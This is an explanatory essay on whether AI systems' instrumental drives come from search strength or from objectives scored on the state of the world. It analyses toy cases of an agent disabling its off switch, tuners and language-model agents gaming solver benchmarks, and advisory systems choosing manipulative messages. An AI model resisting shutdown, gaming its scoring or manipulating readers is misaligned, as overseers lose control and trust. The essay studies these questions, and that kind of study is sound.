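# Optimizing an output versus optimizing world states as a source of instrumental drives

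## What it means to optimize an output or a state of the world

In computer science, an optimizer is a procedure that searches a set of options for one that scores well on some measure. Examples include route planners, chess engines, and SAT solvers, which search for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Many such programs far outperform people at their one task. They stop when they find an answer or run out of time. They do not seek extra hardware or resist a user who closes them.

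According to a well-known argument in AI safety, capable optimizers will show both kinds of behaviour because of *instrumental drives*, which are tendencies to seek something, such as resources or continued operation, because it serves many different final goals. If powerful search were enough to produce these drives, the strongest solvers should show them. They don't, so either today's solvers are too weak or the drives depend on something solvers lack. The main candidate for this missing property is *reach over the world*, the extent to which a system compares its options by their effects on things outside its own output.

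### The classic arguments

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". He used the example of a chess robot, which he developed at more length in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and this one rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If somebody unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so plans that lead to unplugging rank lower than plans that prevent it. Plans that gather computing power and money also rank higher, because computing power improves the robot's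 play and money buys chess books and tutors. The utility function gives no weight to property or human life, so it doesn't count theft or killing against a plan.

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited matter and energy. Giving an agent a modest target may do little to limit this. An agent that maximizes the expected utility of having made 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources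 to check them, because each check slightly raises the probability that there are 32. It would continue as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

Neither argument assumes a built-in desire for power. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, explains that an agent selects whichever policy has the highest expected utility. Convergence is the claim that, for most goals, this policy falls in some class, such as the policies that acquire resources. The utility function needs no term for resources. The article also sets a stricter standard for such claims than people often apply. There must be no better policy that does without resources; it isn't enough that acquiring them is more useful than doing nothing. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenges later writers' use of the convergence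 thesis to argue that AI systems will seek power.

The classic arguments for instrumental drives, by Omohundro and Bostrom, both assume a system with goals about the world. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which was based on his paper, Omohundro said that his claims hold whether the builder uses neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking actions in the world, and a theorem prover that prints a proof and halts does not obviously meet that definition. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation begins from a final goal that extends "some way into the future". He adds that an agent still existing then can act to further the goal. Both arguments leave open what happens when a system has a great deal of search power but no goal about the world.

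### Two kinds of objective

An *output objective* is a score that depends only on the input and the output, whatever happens in the world afterwards. A system that maximizes one computes

output = argmax over *y* in *Y* of *s*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* is the input, *Y* is the set of possible outputs, *s* is the score, and "argmax" means the option for which the quantity is largest. For a SAT solver, *x* is the formula, *Y* holds every assignment of true and false to its variables, and *s* is 1 if the assignment makes the formula true and 0 if it does not.

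A *world-state objective* is a score that depends on how the world outside the system turns out. Here the system computes

action = argmax over *a* in *A* of E[ *U*(future world) | *a* ]

where *A* is the set of available actions, *U* is the utility of a state of the world, and E[ … | *a* ] is the expected value given that the system takes action *a*. This expression needs something that the output objective does without, namely a prediction of what follows from each action.

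Suppose a formula has two satisfying assignments, and printing one of them would happen to lead the operator to buy the machine more memory. Under the output objective, both assignments score 1 and the purchase makes no difference. If *s* is instead the number of formulas the machine will solve over the coming year, and the system can predict the purchase, the assignment that leads to more memory scores higher. The possible outputs and the thoroughness of the search are the same in both cases, so the reason to gain resources comes from the objective.

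The same example shows the limit of an output objective, which makes a solver indifferent to the effects of its output but does not make it avoid harmful ones. A solver that ignores the purchase would also ignore a disaster if the highest-scoring output happened to cause one.

Much of the disagreement about chess programs comes from confusing the two objectives. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once it is off. But "to play good chess" can mean two things. It can mean choosing a strong move in whatever position comes up, in which case switching the machine off makes no move any worse. It can also mean making the future contain a lot of good chess, and only this reading supports Omohundro's conclusion, since switching the machine off would reduce the amount of good chess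 played.

An objective can concern a state of the world even when that state is inside the machine. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is to make the register's value as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. This is still a world-state objective, because the register is a physical object, distinct from the moves the robot outputs, and the robot chooses plans by their effect on the register's future value. The robot therefore still has a reason to guard its power supply.

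### Strength, search space and horizon

*Optimization strength* is how reliably a search finds options that score near the top of its *search space*, the set of options the system can consider and return. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed measuring this in bits, by dividing the total number of outcomes by the number at least as good as the one achieved and taking the base-2 logarithm. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

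The number of bits doesn't measure how much an optimizer affects the world. A Boolean formula with 1,000 variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, so a solver that finds the only satisfying one has exerted 1,000 bits of optimization. A company whose results beat all but one in a million of the alternatives open to it has exerted only about 20 bits, though it affects the world more than the solver does.

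Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* points to a further difficulty. A search algorithm such as a solver can try any option, get feedback on it, and try another, and only the final output matters. A guided missile gets only one flight, and every adjustment changes which adjustments remain possible. The alternatives to that flight never happen, so an observer has to make up the set of outcomes to compare it with. Claims that an agent is a "stronger optimizer" than a solver are therefore imprecise at best. Comparisons of strength are more reliable between systems that do the same task.

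Search space and reach are also easy to confuse. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goals have meaning only relative to the space of chess moves its designers gave it. The post says it is impossible by definition for the program to step outside that space, however much computing power it has. It concedes that a program with options beyond the game could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes, but says that assuming such a program begs the question.

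The Utrecht argument is a sound reply to the idea that computing power alone makes a chess engine dangerous, but it overstates the role of the search space. A program that can print any text has an enormous search space, which includes texts that would persuade someone to buy it a data centre. If the program is scored on whether the text is a valid proof of a given theorem, being persuasive does not raise the score. Conversely, a program restricted to legal chess moves might choose them by how much money a watching sponsor will then give, and it could lose a game on purpose to increase that amount. Instrumental drives require both an objective that depends on effects in the world and options that have such effects. The Utrecht argument addresses only the options.

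The last quantity is the *horizon*, which is how far into the future an objective counts consequences. A system is *myopic* if it optimizes only the score of the present step. A short horizon weakens the case for investment, since hardware bought today may become useful only after the horizon has passed. Discounting, which gives later effects less and less weight, is a weaker restraint than a cut-off. Bostrom notes that an agent that discounts the future exponentially may still keep expanding forever, because the discount reduces the present weight of the resources a distant expedition will use as well as the present weight of what it will gain.

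### Four cases

A *single-shot system* returns one output per input and takes no further action in that task. A *sequential agent* acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Either kind of system can optimize an output or a state of the world, which gives four cases.

| | Scored on the output | Scored on the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-shot** | A SAT solver returns one assignment; the score is whether the formula comes out true | A system picks a single reply by the effect it predicts on the reader |
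| **Sequential** | A chess engine picks move after move; the score is the result under the rules of chess | An agent runs a business for months; the score is the money in its account at the end |

People who contrast a mere predictor with an agent usually have in mind something like the solver at the top left and something like the business agent at the bottom right. The business agent differs from the solver in two ways, because it has further moves to make and its score depends on the world. If it hoards cash and the solver does not, either difference or both could be the cause. Comparing two cases in the same row or the same column isolates one difference.

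The chess engine is the hardest entry to classify and the most instructive. *Selection vs Control* classes chess programs as controllers with a search inside, because each move shapes later ones and the program picks each move by examining many continuations. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* calls such a program a consequentialist, meaning that it selects actions by their predicted results, but only over a narrow domain, the future of the board. Within that domain it behaves instrumentally, defending its pawns when that helps towards checkmate and giving them up when a sacrifice works better. It doesn't compare moves by their effects off the board. The opponent enters the calculation only as a source of legal replies, so the program assigns no value to distracting her. Omohundro's robot also plays chess, but it belongs in the right-hand column because its utility depends on games actually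 won.

Most discussion skips the top-right case, a single reply scored by its effects on the world. Such a system can have a reason to gather resources if its reply can persuade the reader to supply them and this raises its score. It has a weaker reason to survive, because Bostrom's argument rests on what the agent could do later, and this system will do nothing later unless its reply starts some other process. A single-shot system can still have a long horizon, since its score can depend on how one reply affects its reader over ten years, and a sequential agent can be myopic at every step.

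### What could be responsible for the drives

One hypothesis is that strong enough optimization produces instrumental drives, whatever is being optimized. On this view, solvers have no drives because they are not yet strong enough or because their search spaces are too poor. Arbital raises the worry that consequentialist reasoning may be a default result of optimizing anything hard enough. Natural selection has no mind and no model of the future, yet it selected for reproduction so intensely that it eventually produced humans, who plan. A hard enough search for good answers, over a general enough space, might likewise find answers or internal designs that do their own planning. But natural selection was already selecting for effects in the world, since whether organisms reproduced depended on what they did in their surroundings. The analogy therefore shows that this kind of process can produce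 planners, but not that any strong search will.

A second hypothesis is that instrumental drives require reach. If so, they could appear anywhere in the right-hand column of the table, including in the single persuasive reply, but never in the left-hand column, however strong the search. A clear case of a system that optimizes a pure output objective and still seeks resources would refute this hypothesis.

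The third hypothesis is that the drives require both reach and a long horizon. A reply chosen for the reader's reaction in the next minute has reach, but it leaves little time for extra resources to help. If this hypothesis is right, shortening the horizon should remove the drives even where the score still depends on the world. Of the two standard drives, the one toward resources could also appear without the one toward survival, because resources can help within a single step, while survival is useful only if something remains to be done.

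Finally, it may be that *strength matters only once reach is present*. Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the instrumental reasons that apply to it. Arbital says more specifically that a system will see more computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program that achieves more on more hardware, although trial and error could reinforce acquiring computing power without that understanding. A capable business agent would think of protecting its own servers, which a weak one might never do. This hypothesis is compatible with both versions of the reach requirement and conflicts only with the view that strength alone is enough. If it is right, better search should make drives more common among systems scored on the world, but should only improve the answers of systems scored on their output.

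## What a SAT solver, a protein model and an agent each search over

A search can favour gathering resources only if some option it compares would gather them and its score ranks that option higher. Published accounts of how SAT solvers and the protein program AlphaFold work let readers check both conditions. A toy agent, small enough to work out by hand, shows what changes when both hold.

### How a SAT solver finds its answer

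Most modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what the guess forces. If it runs into a contradiction, it adds a constraint that stops it from making the same mistake again. The formula comes as a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or", and every clause has to come out true. Take these three:

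(x or y), (not-x or y), (x or not-y)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the search might run as follows.

1. The solver guesses x = 0.
2. The first clause can now be true only if y = 1, so the solver sets y to 1.
3. The third clause fails, because x and not-y are both 0. This is a conflict.
4. The solver traces the conflict back to the guess and adds a new clause, (x), which requires x to be 1.
5. With x = 1, the second clause forces y = 1. All three clauses hold, and the solver returns x = 1, y = 1.

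The learned clause follows from the first and third clauses, so adding it loses no solutions. In a large formula, such clauses account for most of the reduction in search. A learned clause with three variables rules out an eighth of all assignments, so the solver doesn't have to check them one by one.

The same method can show that a formula has no solution. Suppose the list also contained (not-x or not-y). The solver would learn (x) as before and set y to 1. The new clause would then fail, and the solver would have no guess left to undo. The learned clauses, in order, form a proof that a separate program can check.

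Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used a SAT solver to test whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². They gave each number a variable, true for one group and false for the other. The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. After simplification, the formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables, so the number of possible assignments has more than 1,100 digits. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

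Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, went further with a similar problem. He showed that the numbers from 1 to 160 can be coloured with five colours so that no a + b = c has all three numbers in one colour, and that this is impossible for 1 to 161. The computation ran 2,400 copies of the solver in parallel, which learned 11 trillion clauses and used just over 14 years of processor time in less than three days. The proof was more than two petabytes long, and checking it took another 36 years of processor time. Both projects used *cube-and-conquer*, which splits a problem into millions of smaller ones and gives each to a clause-learning solver. Mathematicians still use it, for instance in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026).

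More hardware would have helped. Heule's first experiments suggested that the job would need many decades of processor time. A few hard subproblems running on one chip could also exhaust the memory and crash every process there. Heule dealt with both problems himself by writing a better rule for choosing which variable to split on and by breaking the hard subproblems into smaller ones before passing them to the solvers.

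A clause-learning SAT solver has no way to obtain more computing time. While it runs, it can set a variable, undo a setting, add or delete a clause, or start over. At the end it returns an assignment of truth values or a proof. "Obtain more computing time" is neither, so the solver can't return it however long it searches. Extra computing time is not part of its score either.

Solvers are therefore good evidence against the claim that strong search alone produces instrumental drives. They are weaker evidence about strong search over richer options, because their search space excludes gathering resources.

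### AlphaFold and the search that ended with training

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms, and outputs a position for each atom other than hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its training.

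Training means adjusting the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce a *loss*, which is a measure of error. AlphaFold's main loss compares the predicted structure with one that experimenters have already measured. The training program lines up the two structures at one small piece of the chain and measures how far each predicted atom lies from its true place. It then lines them up at another piece and measures again. Leaving out scaling factors, the loss is

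loss = average over pieces *k* and atoms *i* of min(*d*ₖᵢ, *c*)

where *d*ₖᵢ is the distance of atom *i* from its true place when the structures line up at piece *k*, and *c* is a cap on how much any one distance can count. Further losses reward the network for predicting distances between amino acids, for filling in hidden parts of the related sequences and for estimating its own accuracy. The main training run used about 10 million samples and took roughly a week on 128 cores of specialised hardware, with four more days of fine-tuning.

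Although the true structure is a fact about the world, matching it is not a world-state objective, because the structure was fixed before the network made its prediction and the prediction could not change it during training. People do act on predictions later. After CASP16, the 2024 round of the field's regular blind test, an assessor used computed structures to suggest possible improvements to three experimental ones. But training scored AlphaFold only on accuracy, so such uses could not have raised its score.

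Nearly all of AlphaFold's optimization happened in training. When someone uses it, the weights stay fixed and the data pass through the network a few times, with the output of each pass fed into the next. Jumper and colleagues read out an intermediate structure after each of the network's 48 main blocks in each of four passes. For most proteins, the structure improved steadily. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged large parts of the fold through many layers before settling on a structure. One could call this a search, but the network only revises one draft of a protein's shape.

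The protein model ends with two small searches. In Jumper and colleagues' setup, five trained networks each predict a structure, and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted confidence. Picking the best of five takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of optimization, compared with thousands of bits in a hard SAT problem. The program then slightly adjusts the atoms' positions to lower the energy in a physical simulation, which removes impossible bond geometry but doesn't make the structure more accurate.

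AlphaFold's breakthrough came at CASP14 in 2020, where its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that at CASP16, predictions for most single proteins matched experiment to about within experimental uncertainty. Predictions for complexes of several proteins could still improve, and complexes involving antibodies were especially hard. For RNA without a known relative to copy from, almost all predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods.

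Researchers have also restored a good deal of search by generating many structures and choosing among them. Raouraoua, Lensink and Brysbaert (2025), in *MassiveFold Data for CASP16-CAPRI*, generated up to 8,040 structures per target. Choosing the best of 8,040, if one could identify it, would take about 13 bits of selection. The gains were largest on most of the difficult contacts between proteins. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 drew a very large number of samples. Liu, Neupane and Cheng (2025), in *Boosting AlphaFold Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction through MSA Engineering*, beat a standard AlphaFold 3 predictor by combining more varied inputs with large-scale sampling and better ranking. More samples do not always help, though. Kryshtafovych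 and colleagues note that the MassiveFold structures, which every CASP16 team could use, mainly improved the results of the less successful teams.

This comes close to varying only the strength of optimization. The network stays the same while the number of candidates rises from a handful to thousands, and the extra search goes into finding better structures. It is weaker evidence on whether hard *training* might produce a network that plans for its own ends, which is the worry that the example of natural selection raises. Heavy training on an output objective seems to have made AlphaFold a refiner of protein shapes, but its data gave it little chance to learn about anything else.

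### A toy agent that can invest

An agent's choices can affect what it can do later. For example, an agent might have a fixed number of steps and be scored on the total units it produces by the end. It can spend each step either working, which yields 1 unit, or preparing. After three steps of preparation, every later step of work yields 2 units.

Preparing takes three steps and doubles the rate of work from one unit per step to two. With 10 steps, preparing first yields 14 units, while working throughout yields 10. With only 5 steps, preparing first yields 4 units and working throughout yields 5, because the two steps left after preparing are too few to make up for the three it took.

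In the next variant, the agent can no longer prepare, but it has an off switch, and there is a one-half chance that somebody will use it to stop the agent after step 4. Disabling the switch takes one step. If the agent has 10 steps and leaves the switch alone, it is sure of the first 4 units and has an even chance of the other 6, for an expected total of 7. If it disables the switch, it gets 9. With a horizon of 4 steps, the switch comes too late to matter, so disabling it wastes a step.

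| Decision | Steps | Units from just working | Units from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for three steps? | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Prepare for three steps? | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Disable the switch? | 10 | 7 (expected) | 9 |
| Disable the switch? | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The general rules are short. If *k* steps of preparation multiply the rate by *m*, preparing wins when the horizon *T* satisfies

*m*(*T* − *k*) > *T*, or equivalently *T* > *mk* / (*m* − 1).

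For *m* = 2 and *k* = 3, the threshold is 6 steps. If the switch stops the agent with probability *q* after step 4, disabling the switch is the better plan when *T* > 4 + 1/*q*. This threshold is also 6 when *q* = 1/2, but rises to 14 when *q* = 1/10. Roughly, shutdown is worth resisting when the horizon is long, the chance of being stopped is high, and preventing it takes little effort.

Each investment also makes the other more valuable. Suppose the 10-step agent can disable the switch as well as prepare. Doing neither yields an expected 7 units, preparing alone yields 8, disabling alone yields 9, and doing both yields 12. Disabling the switch is therefore worth 2 units to an agent that hasn't prepared and 4 units to one that has, because an agent with more resources loses more when somebody stops it.

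None of these comparisons depends on how well the agent searches, but search strength does affect whether it finds the best plan. In the version without the switch, each of 10 steps is either work or preparation, so there are 1,024 possible plans, and exactly one yields 14 units. Suppose the agent draws plans at random and keeps the best. Its chance of having found the 14-unit plan is about 0.1% after one draw, about 62% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000, so a stronger search makes the investment more reliable here.

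With 5 steps the effect reverses, and better search makes the agent less likely to prepare. Half of the 32 possible plans include enough preparation to double the rate, so an agent that picks a plan at random has a 50% chance of choosing one of them. An agent that checks all 32 never prepares, because the best plan is to work at every step. Five steps are too few for the doubled rate to make up for the time spent preparing.

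Changing the objective has an equally large effect. If the 10-step agent is scored on the share of its units that pass inspection, and every unit passes, then any plan that makes at least one unit scores 1. Making more units doesn't raise the score, so the agent has no reason to prepare or to disable the switch. It also has no reason to leave the switch alone, so its choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

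The toy agent is an illustration, and its numbers make investing either clearly good or clearly bad. Real agents face uncertain returns, and preparing or disabling a switch may carry costs that the toy leaves out, such as the reaction of the person whose switch it was. But the example does separate two things that the phrase "a more powerful optimizer" runs together. *Strength decides how reliably the agent finds the best plan, while the objective and the horizon decide which plan is best.*

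### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes *selection*, the kind of optimization a search algorithm does, from *control*, the kind a guided missile does. A SAT solver can back out of a bad guess and lose only some time, but an agent that spends three of its five steps preparing cannot get them back.

The two kinds often occur together. Demski argues that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programs do. The toy agent also works this way, comparing many possible sequences of steps before it carries one out. Searches can also produce controllers. For example, training a network to steer a robot is a search over networks, and the trained network is a controller.

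A search inside a controller can only be as good as its model of the world. Suppose the toy agent has 10 steps, no option to prepare, and a model that leaves out the switch. It compares every plan, correctly finds that working at every step is the best one in its model, and predicts 10 units. It will actually average 7 units, when another available plan would yield 9. More computing time would not fix this mistake, because the error is in the model. Drives towards survival therefore require a model that includes whatever might stop the agent.

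The distinction between selection and control is separate from the one between output objectives and world-state objectives. A thermostat is a controller with a world-state objective, which is to keep a room at the right temperature. It switches the heating on or off according to a reading and compares no plans, so it doesn't stockpile fuel. A program that picks one message from a million by its predicted effect on the reader performs selection, but its choice affects the world through the reader.

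Demski's observation about powerful controllers helps explain why strong search and instrumental drives seem to go together. People who want a capable controller tend to build in a search that compares plans by their effects on the world. Capable agents will therefore usually combine strong search with reach into the world, though solvers show that a system can have the first without the second. Demski treats the distinction between selection and control as a loose one and ends the essay still somewhat confused about it. For example, he counts natural selection as selection, even though it resembles control in that every organism's fate matters as it happens.

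### A solver tuned to run fast

Running time is the hard case for separating solvers cleanly from agents. Users want a solver that answers quickly, but speed depends on the machine and is not a property of the answer.

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) gives examples of the computer's state affecting measured running times. In one, two tuning programs ran the same solver on the same problems, but one gave the full path to the problem file and the other a shorter relative path. The running times differed by up to 20% because the length of the file name changed how the solver's data was laid out in memory. In another, a faulty script left old runs going in the background until they slowed the computer to a standstill. Strictly speaking, a score based on running time is therefore a world-state objective, because it depends on a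 physical event, though its horizon ends when the run does.

It matters which search uses that score. Demski points out that because each evaluation takes time, any clever search contains something like a controller that tries to find the target *quickly*. Solvers mostly do this without measuring time. Heule's rule for splitting a problem sets a variable to true, measures how much the formula simplifies, does the same for false, and favors variables for which both values simplify it a lot. The rule saves years of computation, but it compares only changes to the formula, and the solver is fast because its designer chose the rule well.

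Actual running times enter one level up, in a search over solvers. Many solvers have adjustable settings, and a tuning program looks for the setting that minimizes total cost over a set of practice problems:

best setting = argmin over settings *θ* of the sum over problems *π* of *c*(*θ*, *π*)

where *c* is often the running time. One solver, Riss, has 214 parameters and about 10⁸⁶ possible settings, so this too is a large search.

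If nobody checks the answers, such searches find ways to stop early. Eggensperger and colleagues report that a tuner that blindly minimizes running time will typically settle on a setting that makes the solver crash quickly. In 2012 they tuned a leading solver called Glucose and got an apparent record because the new setting triggered a bug that made Glucose declare some solvable problems unsolvable. Their remedy is a separate program that checks each answer, enforces the time limit and gives crashes and wrong answers the worst score.

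These shortcuts are failures of the objective, but they look nothing like self-preservation. A score that rewards finishing early favours programs that end sooner, including ones that crash. More hardware would also lower the score, but the tuner doesn't collect any because ordinary settings offer no way to get it.

A search over whole programs covers more possibilities than a search over settings. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents rewrote SAT solvers over 70 rounds, with feedback on speed and the number of problems solved. Their best solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, against 334 for the competition's winner when both ran on the same machines. Unlike an assignment of truth values, a program can start extra threads or run several solvers side by side. Yu and colleagues forbade both, in keeping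 with the competition's rules for single-processor solvers.

Yu and colleagues also had to guard against bad answers. In 20 early rounds without their fixed rules, seven failed and eight produced much slower solvers. The agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that the formula was satisfiable, and some edits weakened the proofs. The team also withheld the competition's speed score until after round 33 so that the agents would not learn to optimize for it.

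The toy agent's arithmetic shows when extra hardware would help a program scored on elapsed time. Suppose that getting a second processor takes 3 seconds and doubles the speed. A job that takes 10 seconds on one processor would then take 3 + 5 = 8 seconds, while a 5-second job would take 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. Getting the processor saves time only on jobs longer than 6 seconds, the same threshold as for preparation. A program with this objective and these options could therefore score better by acquiring resources during a long enough job, but it would gain nothing by continuing to run after it had its answer.

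## The dispute over whether giving answers differs from acting

A SAT solver returns a variable assignment and AlphaFold returns a predicted protein structure, and neither output recommends an action. Systems that give advice are harder to judge. People who work on AI risk have argued since at least 2011 about whether a program that searches for the best plan and only prints it has the same reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown as a program that carries the plan out. They have argued mostly in emails, blog posts and chat logs, and many of their premises remain untested.

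### Karnofsky's map program

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up the question while assessing the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In a 2011 email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, he described a general AI as a two-line program whose first line predicts the result of a hypothetical action from a body of data and whose second line prints the prediction. Tallinn doubted that matters would stay so simple. Karnofsky developed the idea into an argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

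1. Google Maps scores many routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. It isn't trying to maximize anything by displaying it, so it has no reason to trick the user.
2. In most software, working out the best action is a separate step from using the result. An *agent* works out which action would maximize some quantity and executes it. A *tool* does the same calculation and explains the result to a person.
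3. Nearly all existing software can run as a tool, and general AI probably could too.
4. General AI could therefore be extremely useful without having goals, and would be far safer in this form than as an agent.

Omohundro's argument for drives doesn't answer this objection. In a passage a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky points out that Omohundro's definition of AI already assumes a system with goals, which is the premise in dispute.

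The tool and the agent run the same search, so they are equally strong optimizers. They differ in what the search covers. Google Maps does compare routes by a predicted effect in the world, the time of arrival, but it doesn't compare the messages it could show the driver. The difference is easier to see in symbols:

best plan = argmax over plans *p* of E[ *U*(future world) | the user carries out *p* ]

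best message = argmax over messages *m* of E[ *U*(future world) | the system displays *m* ]

Karnofsky's tool computes which action would score highest if people implemented it, and displays the result. A system that instead computes which output would lead to the highest-scoring future is an agent that can act only through a screen. It has a reason to misdescribe a plan whenever doing so leads to a higher score, and to word its messages so that people keep it running if that helps. A commenter on the repost noticed that Karnofsky's sketch doesn't settle which of the two the program computes, because its prediction function could predict what happens if people implement an action or what happens if the computation outputs it.

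Tallinn raised three difficulties of his own. The first was that the calculation itself might be unsafe, because a system could turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check its answer. This can happen only if the calculation includes steps that act outside the machine, and a SAT solver's does not. The other two were ways a system could have implicit goals. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, might in effect be maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and nearly every AI system has internal parts that maximize something. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether the system can make an answer true by changing the world.

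Tallinn's last objection was that a tool is unstable, because somebody need only connect a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it what to do next and then does it. In his example, the program asks which packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to take over the world. Neither danger requires the tool to have drives, since Tallinn's loop turns it into an agent and the person in Karnofsky's example is already one.

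Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. A tool that needs more data can explain what to collect and why, and leave the collecting to people. If someone uses a tool to improve its own code, the process can stop after a fixed number of rounds and yield another tool. These answers hold as long as the data requests and code improvements come from the first formula rather than the second.

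### Yudkowsky's answer in 2012

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* argues that the distinction between giving answers and acting sounds clear in English but becomes much less clear when somebody tries to write the program. Karnofsky had sketched a loop that checks every possible action and reports the one with the highest utility. Yudkowsky listed four parts of the sketch that nobody knew how to build: the parts for understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without checking every plan, and explaining the plan.

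He pointed out that even a route finder can't practically examine every route. Faster methods don't guarantee the best one, so the answer depends partly on which routes the algorithm finds easily. This gets worse with harder problems. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube takes at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. A planner that beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code, which is far more than people expect from something they think of as a map.

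His argument about explanation is more directly relevant to drives. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The natural fix is to require that the user understand the plan, but this means selecting explanations by their effect on the user's mind.

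Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how giving answers can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program tells him with great confidence that he will soon die of it, because it predicts that this message will drive him to suicide, which would remove the disease at no cost. Scoring answers by the patient's happiness instead would favor answers that get him to take drugs.

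This is a good objection to a tool that optimizes its explanations, because such a tool has moved from the first formula to the second. It is much weaker against a planner that prints its result in a fixed format, even an unhelpful one. People who use that planner must either trust its plans or use only the ones they can check. Karnofsky's tool is safest when its explanations are least tailored to the reader, which makes it less useful than he expected.

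The two also disagreed about what software normally does. In response to the third premise, Yudkowsky said that a computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate memory, a car doesn't suggest changes to its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He argued that the programs people notice are the ones that advise them.

### Why people build agents anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern makes this last point central to a longer case against tools. The two main arguments are about which systems people will choose to build and which will perform better, not about what tools want, despite the title.

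The economic argument is that a person who approves each step slows everything down. If human oversight takes half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Over time, people may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Customers also mostly want the result rather than advice, as when someone who asks for directions would usually prefer just to be at the destination.

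The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that no human game contained. In one toy problem that Gwern cites, choosing which examples to label reduces the number needed for an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Ignoring constant factors, an error rate of one in a thousand then takes about 10 examples instead of about 1,000. There is also a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always choose not to act.

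If these arguments are right, agents will outcompete tools in the market, and companies do now sell agents that write code and operate computers. But market demand for agents doesn't give tools a drive to survive. Some of the "actions" Gwern lists also have no effect outside the program. For example, a network's choice of which part of an image to process further resembles a SAT solver's choice of which variable to set. A program that searches the internet for useful images, by contrast, is acting in the world.

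Gwern also argues, much more briefly, that an intelligent tool will contain planners, which may discover dangerous instrumental drives while "planning how to plan" and then act on them. Gwern says this seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that learned only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. GPT-3's imitation shows that a predictor can produce agent-like text when the text calls for it, but not that a planner inside the predictor was pursuing its own goals.

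### Intellectual problems and outcomes in the world

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, defended a version of Karnofsky's distinction in a long online discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021. They disagreed about whether "solving intellectual problems" is a safer kind of work than "achieving outcomes in the world".

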